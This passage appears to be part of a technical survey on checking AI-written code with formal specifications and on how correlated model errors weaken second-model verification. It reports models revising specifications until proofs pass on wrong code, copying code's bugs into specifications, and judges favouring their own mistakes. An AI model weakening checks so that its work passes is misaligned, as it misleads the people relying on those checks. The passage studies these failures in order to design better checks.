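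If someone deletes the `exists` line, the code still verifies, although the contract now accepts 100 as the maximum of 1, 2 and 3. When GPT-4 writes a new contract from the docstring, it includes the missing line, so Dafny can't prove the two contracts equivalent.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs that they had written by hand, and on four faulty variants of each. Clover rejected all 240 faulty variants, which Dafny alone would have accepted. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs in a single run, and 52 (87%) with up to ten attempts per check. Most of the wrongly rejected programs failed because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax. Clover also rejected nine of 33 programs from an outside collection, and six of those nine had real faults that their writers had missed.

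No single check was this good. When the researchers weakened only the contract, rebuilding the contract from the docstring exposed all 60 cases, but rebuilding the code from the contract exposed just 26, probably because GPT-4 could identify a familiar task from an incomplete contract and still generate the right program. The docstring comparison was also lenient and often missed information that only one docstring contained.

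The checks also tended to pass or fail together. If they had been independent, about 59% of correct programs would have passed all six in a single run, but 75% did. Easy programs passed everything, so six passes are weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be.

### A misreading that passes all six

In each class of faulty variant, at least one of the three documents was still right. In the hardest class, the contract and docstring were weakened to match, but the change could still be detected from the original code. Sun and colleagues left out the class in which all three documents change. They considered most such cases meaningless or easy to detect, but made an exception for the "corner case" in which the three changes agree, as they do in a shared misreading.

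Sun and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that Clover can't detect an edge case missing from all three documents. They had not seen this happen and thought it would be rare, because models learn from human writing. Another experiment provides some evidence for their view. GPT-4 wrote both the code and the contract from the docstring, with 20 attempts for each of the 60 programs. Clover accepted at least one correct answer for 39 programs and never accepted an incorrect one, even though GPT-4 both wrote and checked the answers. But these were textbook tasks, and the researchers required each docstring to determine a single result for every input. They excluded two programs from the outside collection because their docstrings didn't.

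Their mathematical model of a single check makes the assumption explicit. Let c₀ be the chance that two documents with different meanings nevertheless match under the model's preferred reading. Let u be the small chance that the model produces a match by accident. If the model's other assumptions hold exactly:

```
P(a mismatched pair passes) ≤ c₀ + (1 − c₀) × u
```

This has the same form as the bound for the two-channel safety system, with c₀ in place of C. Sun and colleagues assume that c₀ is close to 0. If c₀ is 10%, no improvement in u can bring the bound below 10%.

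The shop owner's request shows what happens when c₀ is large. Suppose the docstring is her sentence, "orders over $50 ship free", and the model takes it to mean the total before discounts nine times out of ten. If the code and contract share that misreading, the contract that the model rebuilds from her sentence will match the faulty contract 90% of the time, but would match a correct one only 10% of the time. Allowing ten attempts raises the correct contract's chance of matching at least once to 65%, but it also makes the faulty one almost certain to pass.

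The problem is worse if the model also writes the docstring, because it might turn her sentence into "shipping is free when the subtotal is over $50". The code, contract and docstring would then agree, and even a perfect reader could rebuild each from the others, because none of them contains her original sentence.

### Later work on contracts that verify

Clover's test programs became a standard benchmark. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude-4-sonnet solved 76% of them, but none of 2,389 new, harder problems, even with four attempts. To judge an answer without a reference contract, they had Dafny check that the code satisfies the contract and that the contract allows no result other than the code's.

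The second direction eliminates weak contracts. If a contract for the maximum of two numbers requires only that the result be at least as large as the first, it allows many results, so Dafny can't prove that they all equal the program's output. But a contract that sets the shipping fee to $0 when the subtotal is over $50, and to $6 otherwise, exactly matches the faulty shipping code, so it would pass in both directions. Zeng and colleagues therefore proposed that the system also translate the contract back into English for the user to confirm. In their experiments, a model stood in for the user.

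Amster and colleagues returned to the Clover programs in 2026, using 182 of the faulty variants, all of which still verify. When they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a requirement and a contract together and asked in a single question whether they agreed, it wrongly objected to 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the cases where the requirement was at fault. Their explanation is that a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the contract to describe sorting. In their tool, one model puts the contract into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the two English texts. On the Dafny programs, the average of the tool's accuracy rates for faithful and faulty pairs was 93%, compared with 84% for the single question. Part of the gain came from better instructions, since the single question reached 89% when it included the same list of things to look for.

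Like Clover, this tool assumes that the requirement is clear. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions more generally that translating something into another language and back isn't always a reliable test of the first translation.

Faulty contracts are common outside textbook examples too. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13,716 Rust files with contracts written by models. Of the files that the verifier accepted, only 42% went unflagged by three more checks, which looked for trivial contracts, tried each contract on known inputs and outputs, and compared it with a reference contract. One function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection. Its contract required the right length but didn't require the list to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would have accepted [9].

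The 42% probably understates how many contracts were right, because a prover can fail to show that two equivalent contracts are equivalent. Some reference contracts may also have been wrong, since reviewers marked 36 of 61 suspicious ones as possibly defective.

### Specifications for 903 wrong programs

A model that writes a specification for existing code can copy the code's mistakes, as models do when they write tests for faulty code. Wang and colleagues measured how often this leads a verifier to accept a wrong program. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers.

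Three models received the problem statement and the code, with no hint about whether the code was right, and wrote specifications in ACSL, a contract language for C. A verifier called Frama-C then tried to prove that the code met each specification.

On a wrong program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail, but a proof can also fail for other reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore turned each specification into checks that run with the program. They ran the faulty program on up to 40 contest tests, starting with those it was known to fail, and recorded which results the specification rejected. They labelled the specifications as follows:

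| Label | Proof | Meaning | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Follows the requirement and exposes the error | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong | Fails | Doesn't match the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | Succeeds | Follows the faulty code | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | Succeeds | Asks too little to expose the error | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Other | Either | Not reliably classifiable | 82 | 303 | 116 |
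| Invalid | None | Not acceptable ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid specifications than the other two, but hardly any more that were faithful. The verifier accepted 83 wrong programs with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 33 with GPT-5.5's and 69 with DeepSeek's. In all three cases, misled specifications outnumbered weak ones, though only narrowly for DeepSeek.

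The label "correct" is approximate. A specification received this label if the proof failed and the running checks stopped more than 40% of the wrong results. The rule didn't require the specification to accept right results, so one that rejected everything could have qualified. But the rule may be too strict overall, because human readers checked 150 of the specifications and judged 41 correct, while the rule labeled only 29 correct.

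The split between misled and weak specifications is less certain than their total. The published rule classifies a verified specification as weak if the runtime checks let most wrong results through and stop few right ones, and as misled otherwise. But if the proof is valid, the checks should never stop the program, except on inputs that the precondition excludes. A specification that copied the faulty formula exactly would therefore let everything through and be classified as weak rather than misled. The human readers' labels are better evidence, with 48 of the 150 specifications judged misled and 27 weak, so copying seems to be the more common problem.

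The source of a specification can affect which bugs it helps expose, as a small case from working software shows. *LLM2Alloy* (Rashid and Malik, 2026) examines Flipper, a Python library for switching software features on and off. Flipper's documentation requires every switch to have a unique name, but its code never checks for duplicates. GPT-4o wrote one specification from the documentation and another from the code, both in the formal language Alloy. The first treated uniqueness as a property to check, and the tests GPT-4o derived from it exposed the bug in all three runs. Tests from the code-based specification, which assumed that names were unique, never exposed it.

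Hiding the code wasn't enough in this case. GPT-4o also wrote tests directly from the documentation, 37 in each run, and none of them used a duplicate name. Rashid and Malik suggest that writing the rule formally made the model treat it as something to test. That is plausible, but the evidence is one bug in one library.

### Why a failed proof is weak evidence

If specifications for right programs almost always verified, a failed proof would be a useful warning. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, they usually failed too. Here are the failure rates when the models had both the requirement and the code, counting invalid specifications as failures:

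| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| Wrong programs | 91% | 96% | 92% |

Many of these failures are unrelated to the requirement. The verifier may reject the syntax or run out of time. For a program with a loop, it also needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. The model may supply an invariant that is wrong or too weak. For correct programs with nested loops, the verifier accepted only 6 of 516 specifications.

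Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, found a similar gap with another C verifier. In tests on 303 functions, models preserved the intended behaviour in over 90% of cases, but only 31% of the results verified. The researchers repaired a sample of the failures by hand and attributed 94% of the errors to the models' limited knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules about memory.

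A faithful specification can even be harder to prove than a copy of the code. One of the contest problems defines a figure made of square cells. The figure of order 1 is a single cell, and each later figure adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. The program correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it put that formula in the postcondition, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the problem does:

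```
cells(1) = 1
cells(n) = cells(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)     for n ≥ 2
```

The two definitions agree. For example, both give 5 cells for n = 2 and 13 for n = 3. But proving that they agree for every n requires an induction proof that the verifier couldn't complete automatically. The specification that followed the requirement therefore failed verification, while the one that repeated the code passed.

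The totals for the correct programs show the same tendency. Across the three models, 23% of specifications verified when the model received only the code, 18% with the code and the requirement, and 9% with the requirement and only the function's signature. Ranking these methods by how many proofs succeed would put the code-only method first, even though it never uses the requirement.

### Repairing a specification until it passes

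Many tools return the verifier's error message to the model and ask it to try again until the proof succeeds. This works well if the code is right, because the failure must come from the specification or the proof. If the code is wrong, a failed proof may be the correct result, and a tool that keeps revising the specification can remove the condition that exposed the error.

In the shipping example, the correct postcondition uses `subtotal - discount > 50`, and the proof fails because the code ignores discounts. If the model is allowed to change only the specification, the easiest repair is to delete `- discount`. The proof then succeeds, but the specification no longer matches what the owner intended.

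Wang and colleagues designed a workflow called RULER to reduce this risk. The model first works out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It then writes the full specification with the code in view and can revise it in up to three rounds, using the verifier's messages. After each round, a model acting as judge decides whether to continue, and it can end the revisions even if the proof still fails.

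On correct programs, the full workflow increased the number of verified specifications from 277 to 364 out of 1,500. On wrong programs, it increased the number of faithful specifications from 676 to 799 out of 2,709. Nearly all of the gain on wrong programs came from the repair rounds, because starting from the requirement produced only four more faithful specifications in total.

GPT-5.5 was the exception. On wrong programs, repair raised its valid specifications from 727 to 846 but lowered its faithful ones from 256 to 251. The number of faithful specifications was highest after the first round and then declined. A net loss of five is small, and some of the changes may have made specifications unclassifiable rather than misled. But the result fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the model couldn't tell when a specification already matched the requirement, so it kept changing it. Repair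 did not consistently make misled specifications rarer for any model.

*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) counts a result as a success only if the proof succeeds and a separate check accepts the specification as matching the requirement. The check isn't a proof, so it can still miss an error that it shares with the specification.

### Comparison with informal reasoning

Wang and colleagues also compared formal specifications with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model goes through the program, describes in ordinary language what is true at each point, and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. The method uses no formal specification or proof.

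HoarePrompt's published balanced accuracy averaged 0.79, while the best formal method's was 0.27. The formal method scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing because of an unusual scoring rule. A wrong program counted as wrongly accepted unless its specification was labelled "correct", even if the proof had failed. The next table, calculated from the published counts and rates, counts a program as accepted only if its proof succeeded or HoarePrompt approved it. The last two rows assume that half of all programs checked are wrong.

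| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted by proof | 15% | 25% | 16% |
| Correct programs accepted by HoarePrompt | 61% | 88% | 79% |
| Wrong programs accepted by proof | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong programs accepted by HoarePrompt | 20% | 6% | 25% |
| Share of proved programs that are wrong | 39% | 13% | 33% |
| Share of HoarePrompt-approved programs that are wrong | 25% | 7% | 24% |

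Scored this way, the formal method does a little better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy between 0.53 and 0.61. It accepts fewer wrong programs than HoarePrompt does, but it accepts so few correct ones that wrong programs make up a larger share of those accepted than with HoarePrompt. A proof against a specification from GPT-5.4-mini would reduce the share of wrong programs only from 50% to 39%.

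The comparison isn't entirely fair. HoarePrompt ran on 557 of the programs, while the proof figures cover all 1,403. It also used four to eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the basic formal method. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, which probably did more harm to a method in which the model writes a specification in one step than to one in which it has to reason in writing.

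Other features of the study limit how far its results generalize. The researchers couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, often because the specifications used helper definitions that the running checks couldn't handle. Some of these specifications may have been faithful. Contest problems are also more precise than most requests for software, so they are harder to misread.

People wrote the faulty programs, and the models saw the code when they wrote the specifications. The study therefore measures how often a model copies someone else's error. A model that misreads a requirement while coding might make the same mistake in its specification even without looking at the code, but the study didn't measure how often that happens.

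### One model writing both

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that. It used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests for the fix. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each report or request along with the project's code. In the main comparison, the agent had to write a specification of the corrected behaviour, prove that a small model of its fix met the specification, and submit the actual fix.

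Writing a specification didn't help the agent. It passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks without one, and on 83.8% to 85.6% with one, depending on the verifier. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, it passed on 94.0% to 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the agent still scored about 7 percentage points higher with a correct specification than with that information alone.

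In one run, the agent completed a proof for its fix in 498 of the 500 tasks. Of those fixes, 429 (86.1%) passed the hidden tests and 69 failed. The pass rate for the whole run was 86.2%. Since almost every fix had a proof, having one gave no indication of whether the fix was right.

Ma and colleagues describe one of the 69 in detail, which involves a date menu in Django, a framework for building websites. The site crashed if a visitor sent an enormous number as the year, such as 1234567821345678. The code already handled ordinary impossible dates by returning the numbers as text. The agent extended this to enormous years, which stopped the crash but made the menu return "1234567821345678-1-1". The maintainers' fix instead returns "0-0-0", which the form rejects as an invalid date.

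The agent's specification required valid dates to produce a formatted date and all others to produce "the fallback". It didn't specify the fallback's text, so the agent's fix and the maintainers' fix both satisfied it, and the proof succeeded on the first attempt. The agent had also reproduced the crash and seen the new output, but took that output as confirmation that the fix worked.

The agent wrote that specification after its fix, so it could have been describing its own code. But in a separate run, the same model wrote the specification first, again treated every rejected date alike, and then made the same change to the code without being asked. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the model consistently misreads the task. The misreading causes a wrong result in the code and an omission in the specification, so the specification is closer to what Wang and colleagues label "weak"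 than to what they label "misled".

Ma and colleagues had other models audit the agent's specifications. The auditors rejected 92% of those written alongside failed fixes and 51% of those written alongside successful ones. A rate near 100% is expected for failed fixes, because a specification that a wrong fix satisfies must omit something or get something wrong. The 51% is more surprising, because the agent had solved the problem in those cases. The usual fault was covering only part of the required behaviour.

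Besides omissions, the auditors recorded specifications that contradicted the correct behaviour, so that a correct fix would fail to verify. Any fix that satisfies such a specification must share its error. These contradictions were 27 percentage points more common with failed fixes than with successful ones, so they affected at least 27% of the specifications for failed fixes. About 15% of fixes failed, so failed fixes with contradictory specifications made up at least 4% of all tasks, or about 20 of the 500.

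This estimate is rough because it relies on the auditors' judgement and on the small verified model matching the actual fix. The hidden tests also miss some errors. When auditors searched for inputs on which the agent's unaided fixes behaved differently from the maintainers', the share of tasks with a fix that survived fell from 85% to 58%. Because the agent wrote the code and the specification in one session, the estimate also combines misreadings that it made twice with errors that it copied from one to the other. To separate them, researchers would need to have the model write the code and the specification from the requirement in separate sessions, then count how often the specification accepts the code's wrong results.

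## Whether a different model gives an independent check

If a model tends to misread a task the same way each time, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently did with the Django date menu, a different model could write the specification or the tests, or judge the result. Models from different companies are trained differently, so they might make different mistakes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much their mistakes differ.

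### Twelve models on 224 problems

In the largest comparison of programs, published in July 2026, Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models, including GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, solve 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Each prompt either gave a plain instruction, asked the model to reason step by step, or asked for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style, about 200,000 in all. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed at least one of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other test.

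To measure shared failure, the researchers counted the tests that two programs both failed and compared that number with what independence predicts. If the programs fail F1 and F2 of T tests, and O tests are failures for both, the score is:

```
E = F1·F2 / T
Z = (O − E) / √( F1·F2·(T − F1)·(T − F2) / (T²·(T − 1)) )
```

E is the number of shared failures expected if the programs fail independently, and Z is how many standard deviations the observed number is from E. If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails two, E is 0.6. If the first program fails both tests that the second fails, Z is (2 − 0.6)/0.61, or about 2.3.

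On ordinary inputs, the average score was 2.04. With ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3, the maximum, so the programs were much closer to failing identically than independently. Pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models. Using the same prompt style instead of different ones changed the score by only 0.03, so asking a model for an unconventional solution did almost nothing to make its failures different.

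The scores behind this average varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with a score of 0.80. Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two weaker models from different companies, scored 2.40.

On boundary inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, the average score rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. Part of the rise comes from the formula, because the highest possible score for T tests is √(T − 1), and each problem had about 21 boundary tests and ten ordinary ones. Dividing by that maximum gives a correlation of about 0.68 for ordinary inputs and 0.77 for boundary inputs. This smaller rise would disappear if the three basic tests were taken from the ten ordinary ones.

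The score also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the shared failures may reflect hard tests rather than shared mistakes, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To find the mistakes themselves, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, many programs used a slow loop where a direct formula would do, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. Programs that share a mistake can also fail in different ways. In another problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of using only totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

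### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

Nogueira and colleagues then formed groups of three and five programs and decided each test by majority vote. A group counted as correct only if its majority passed every test. They compared the improvement over the group's average member with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

For example, if three programs each fail one of ten tests, none is correct by itself. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass all ten tests about 75% of the time. If groups like this passed 33% of the time, voting would have achieved 0.33/0.75, or 44%, of the gain expected from independent failures.

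| How the group was formed | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and in groups of three it helped all twelve. But it achieved less than half of the possible gain, and adding two more programs didn't recover any of the rest. Across all groups, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. It would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently.

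Groups of five programs from one model were correct more often than mixed groups (94% compared with 91%) because the strongest models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied most of the single-model groups. Even the best pair of models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Someone who could identify the best model in advance would therefore have done better to use it alone than to take a vote that included other models.

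These were mostly small or older models, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the largest ones. The problem doesn't seem to have gone away with newer agents. When they repeated the launch interceptor experiment, most of the pairs with identical failures came from different agents.

### Giving the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail the same test with different outputs, and comparing them would then reveal the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

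| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Choices per question | 4 | mostly 10 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from oddities in the human ratings, because these would look like errors shared by every model.

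Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to their predicted agreement, and accuracy mattered far more. For models from different developers, the regression predicts 52% agreement when both are one standard deviation below average accuracy, 60% when both are average, and 74% when both are one standard deviation above. On the Hugging Face data, where many models are adaptations of the same few originals, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above added 5.

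A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In another test, each model graded the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

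### Whether stronger models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models have more distinctive failures in programming, but they counted a failure as shared when both programs failed the same test, whatever the programs output. The two findings therefore describe different events, though they seem to conflict.

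An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer on 120 of them, or 40%. Two strong models are both wrong on 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on 30, or 75%. The strong models agree more often when both are wrong, but they produce a quarter as many shared wrong answers.

Strong models also miss different questions than weak models do. A strong model gets most easy questions right, so its remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Some apparent errors may also come from a wrong answer key, in which case two accurate models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. In the programming study, by contrast, weak models shared simple faults such as the slow loop, and the strong models avoided them.

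The comparisons also involve different pairs. In the regression, agreement is highest when both models are accurate. Nogueira and colleagues mostly compared strong models with weaker ones, and their least similar pair combined the strongest model with a middling one. When they paired strong models with each other, voting captured only a moderate share of the possible gain.

The form of the question can also change how often models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) asked models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two ways. With multiple-choice answers, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on ten. This is probably because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly from a short list, and in a large group at least one usually will. A short list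 also makes it easier for two wrong answers to match by chance. The 60% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for programs or specifications, which can be wrong in many more ways.

Chen also gave 18 models 63 hard programming problems, and all 18 failed on five of them. With so few problems, the underlying rate at which all 18 fail could be from about 3% to 18%. On those five, no second model from the group would have supplied a correct program, though two wrong programs might still have given different results.

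### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues directly tested whether models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, share fewer errors. Fifteen open models classified fixed statements as true or false. The main results come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true.

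With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, at 0.35 compared with 0.42, but the share of false statements that both accepted was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

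Part of the explanation is that two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy, but false agreement still fell by only about one point with the first probe and not at all with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families doesn't help much in predicting how often they will falsely agree.

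The formula for false agreement given earlier explains why the correlation made so little difference. Suppose the first model wrongly accepts 20% of false statements. The table shows how often both models would be wrong with different second models:

| Second model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |

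Lowering the correlation to 0.26 helps about as much as lowering the second model's error rate from 20% to 15%. If the model from the other family is wrong 26% of the time instead of 20%, its extra errors cancel the benefit of its lower correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of statements, false agreement was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

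Diversity still matters, and it matters relatively more as models improve, provided that the second model is also accurate. If each model is wrong on only 2% of false statements, independent errors would coincide on 0.04% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both models are wrong on about 0.75%, almost entirely because of the correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would then cut false agreement by about a quarter, compared with a sixth in the table.

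Chen found that among 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote of three was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard set of questions. But when the models were of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points.

Comparing answers can still be useful when voting on them isn't, as with the launch interceptor programs. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, disagreement between the probes flagged about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors.

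### A second model as reviewer or tester

Reviewing another model's work is closer to what developers do than answering the same questions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors that Claude Opus 4.6 had planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts it had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found a combined 64 errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found a combined 85.

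GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that is not statistically significant. A program identified which errors each review had found, partly by matching words with descriptions in Korean. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

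*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared models as test-writers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests for working Python code, and the experimenter made small deliberate changes to the code to see which ones the tests missed. Then either Claude or an OpenAI model wrote more tests to catch the missed changes. The first experiment found no difference between the two models. In the second, where both started from identical tests, Claude caught 78% of the remaining changes and the OpenAI model caught about 18 percentage points more, with a wide uncertainty range of 4 to 35 points. Part of that gap came from technical failures in one of the setups.

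A limit on output length cut off the wordier model's replies, which made the effect of using a different company's model look overwhelming in an earlier analysis of the first experiment. Studies that compare models can easily mistake a difference between setups for a difference between the models' errors.

The evidence that a model shouldn't judge its own answers is better. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer. The answers weren't labelled by source, and the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how readily the judges accepted each model's errors. This supports using a different model for the verdict, although medical images are very different from code and specifications.

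### From answers and programs to specifications

None of these studies measured how often a specification written by one model accepts the mistakes in a program written by another. Their general finding that errors are correlated probably still applies, because both models have to understand the same requirement. But the published rates don't carry over, because some differences between the studies and this case would raise them and others would lower them.

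A specification avoids many errors of method, such as a slow loop, so it should be a more independent check for those faults than a second program. However, Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems that allowed several valid outputs and chose ones with precise descriptions and one correct behaviour, which they describe as a best case for independence. Shared misreadings could be much more common when a request is ambiguous.

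A specification can also miss an error because it leaves out a case. Counting matching wrong answers, as in the multiple-choice study, would not detect such omissions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) has the closest evidence on how models read ordinary sentences. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The shop owner's request could be put in the same form by asking whether "a $60 order with a $15 discount ships free" follows from "orders over $50 ship free". The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

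From the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.39, Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

```
9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2
```

With the same correlation between their errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the main set of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong.

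People disagree on many of these items, so a "wrong" answer could be a reasonable minority reading. In a specification, that reading might be the one the customer intended. The 9% is therefore a reason not to treat agreement among several companies' models as proof of what a sentence means, but it is not an estimate of how often models misread a request.

A different model can also copy the code's mistakes into its specification. People wrote the faulty C programs that Wang and colleagues studied, but the models' specifications still sometimes followed the code. A second model should therefore interpret the requirement before it sees the code.

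The benefit of using a different model depends on how it interprets the particular sentence. Suppose one model takes "orders over $50" to mean the total before discounts 90% of the time, and has written code using that reading. If the same model writes a specification in a new session, it has a 10% chance of choosing the other reading and exposing the mistake. A different model that chooses each reading half the time has a 50% chance. But if the second model also chooses the before-discount reading 90% of the time, the chance is still 10%, even if a different company made it.
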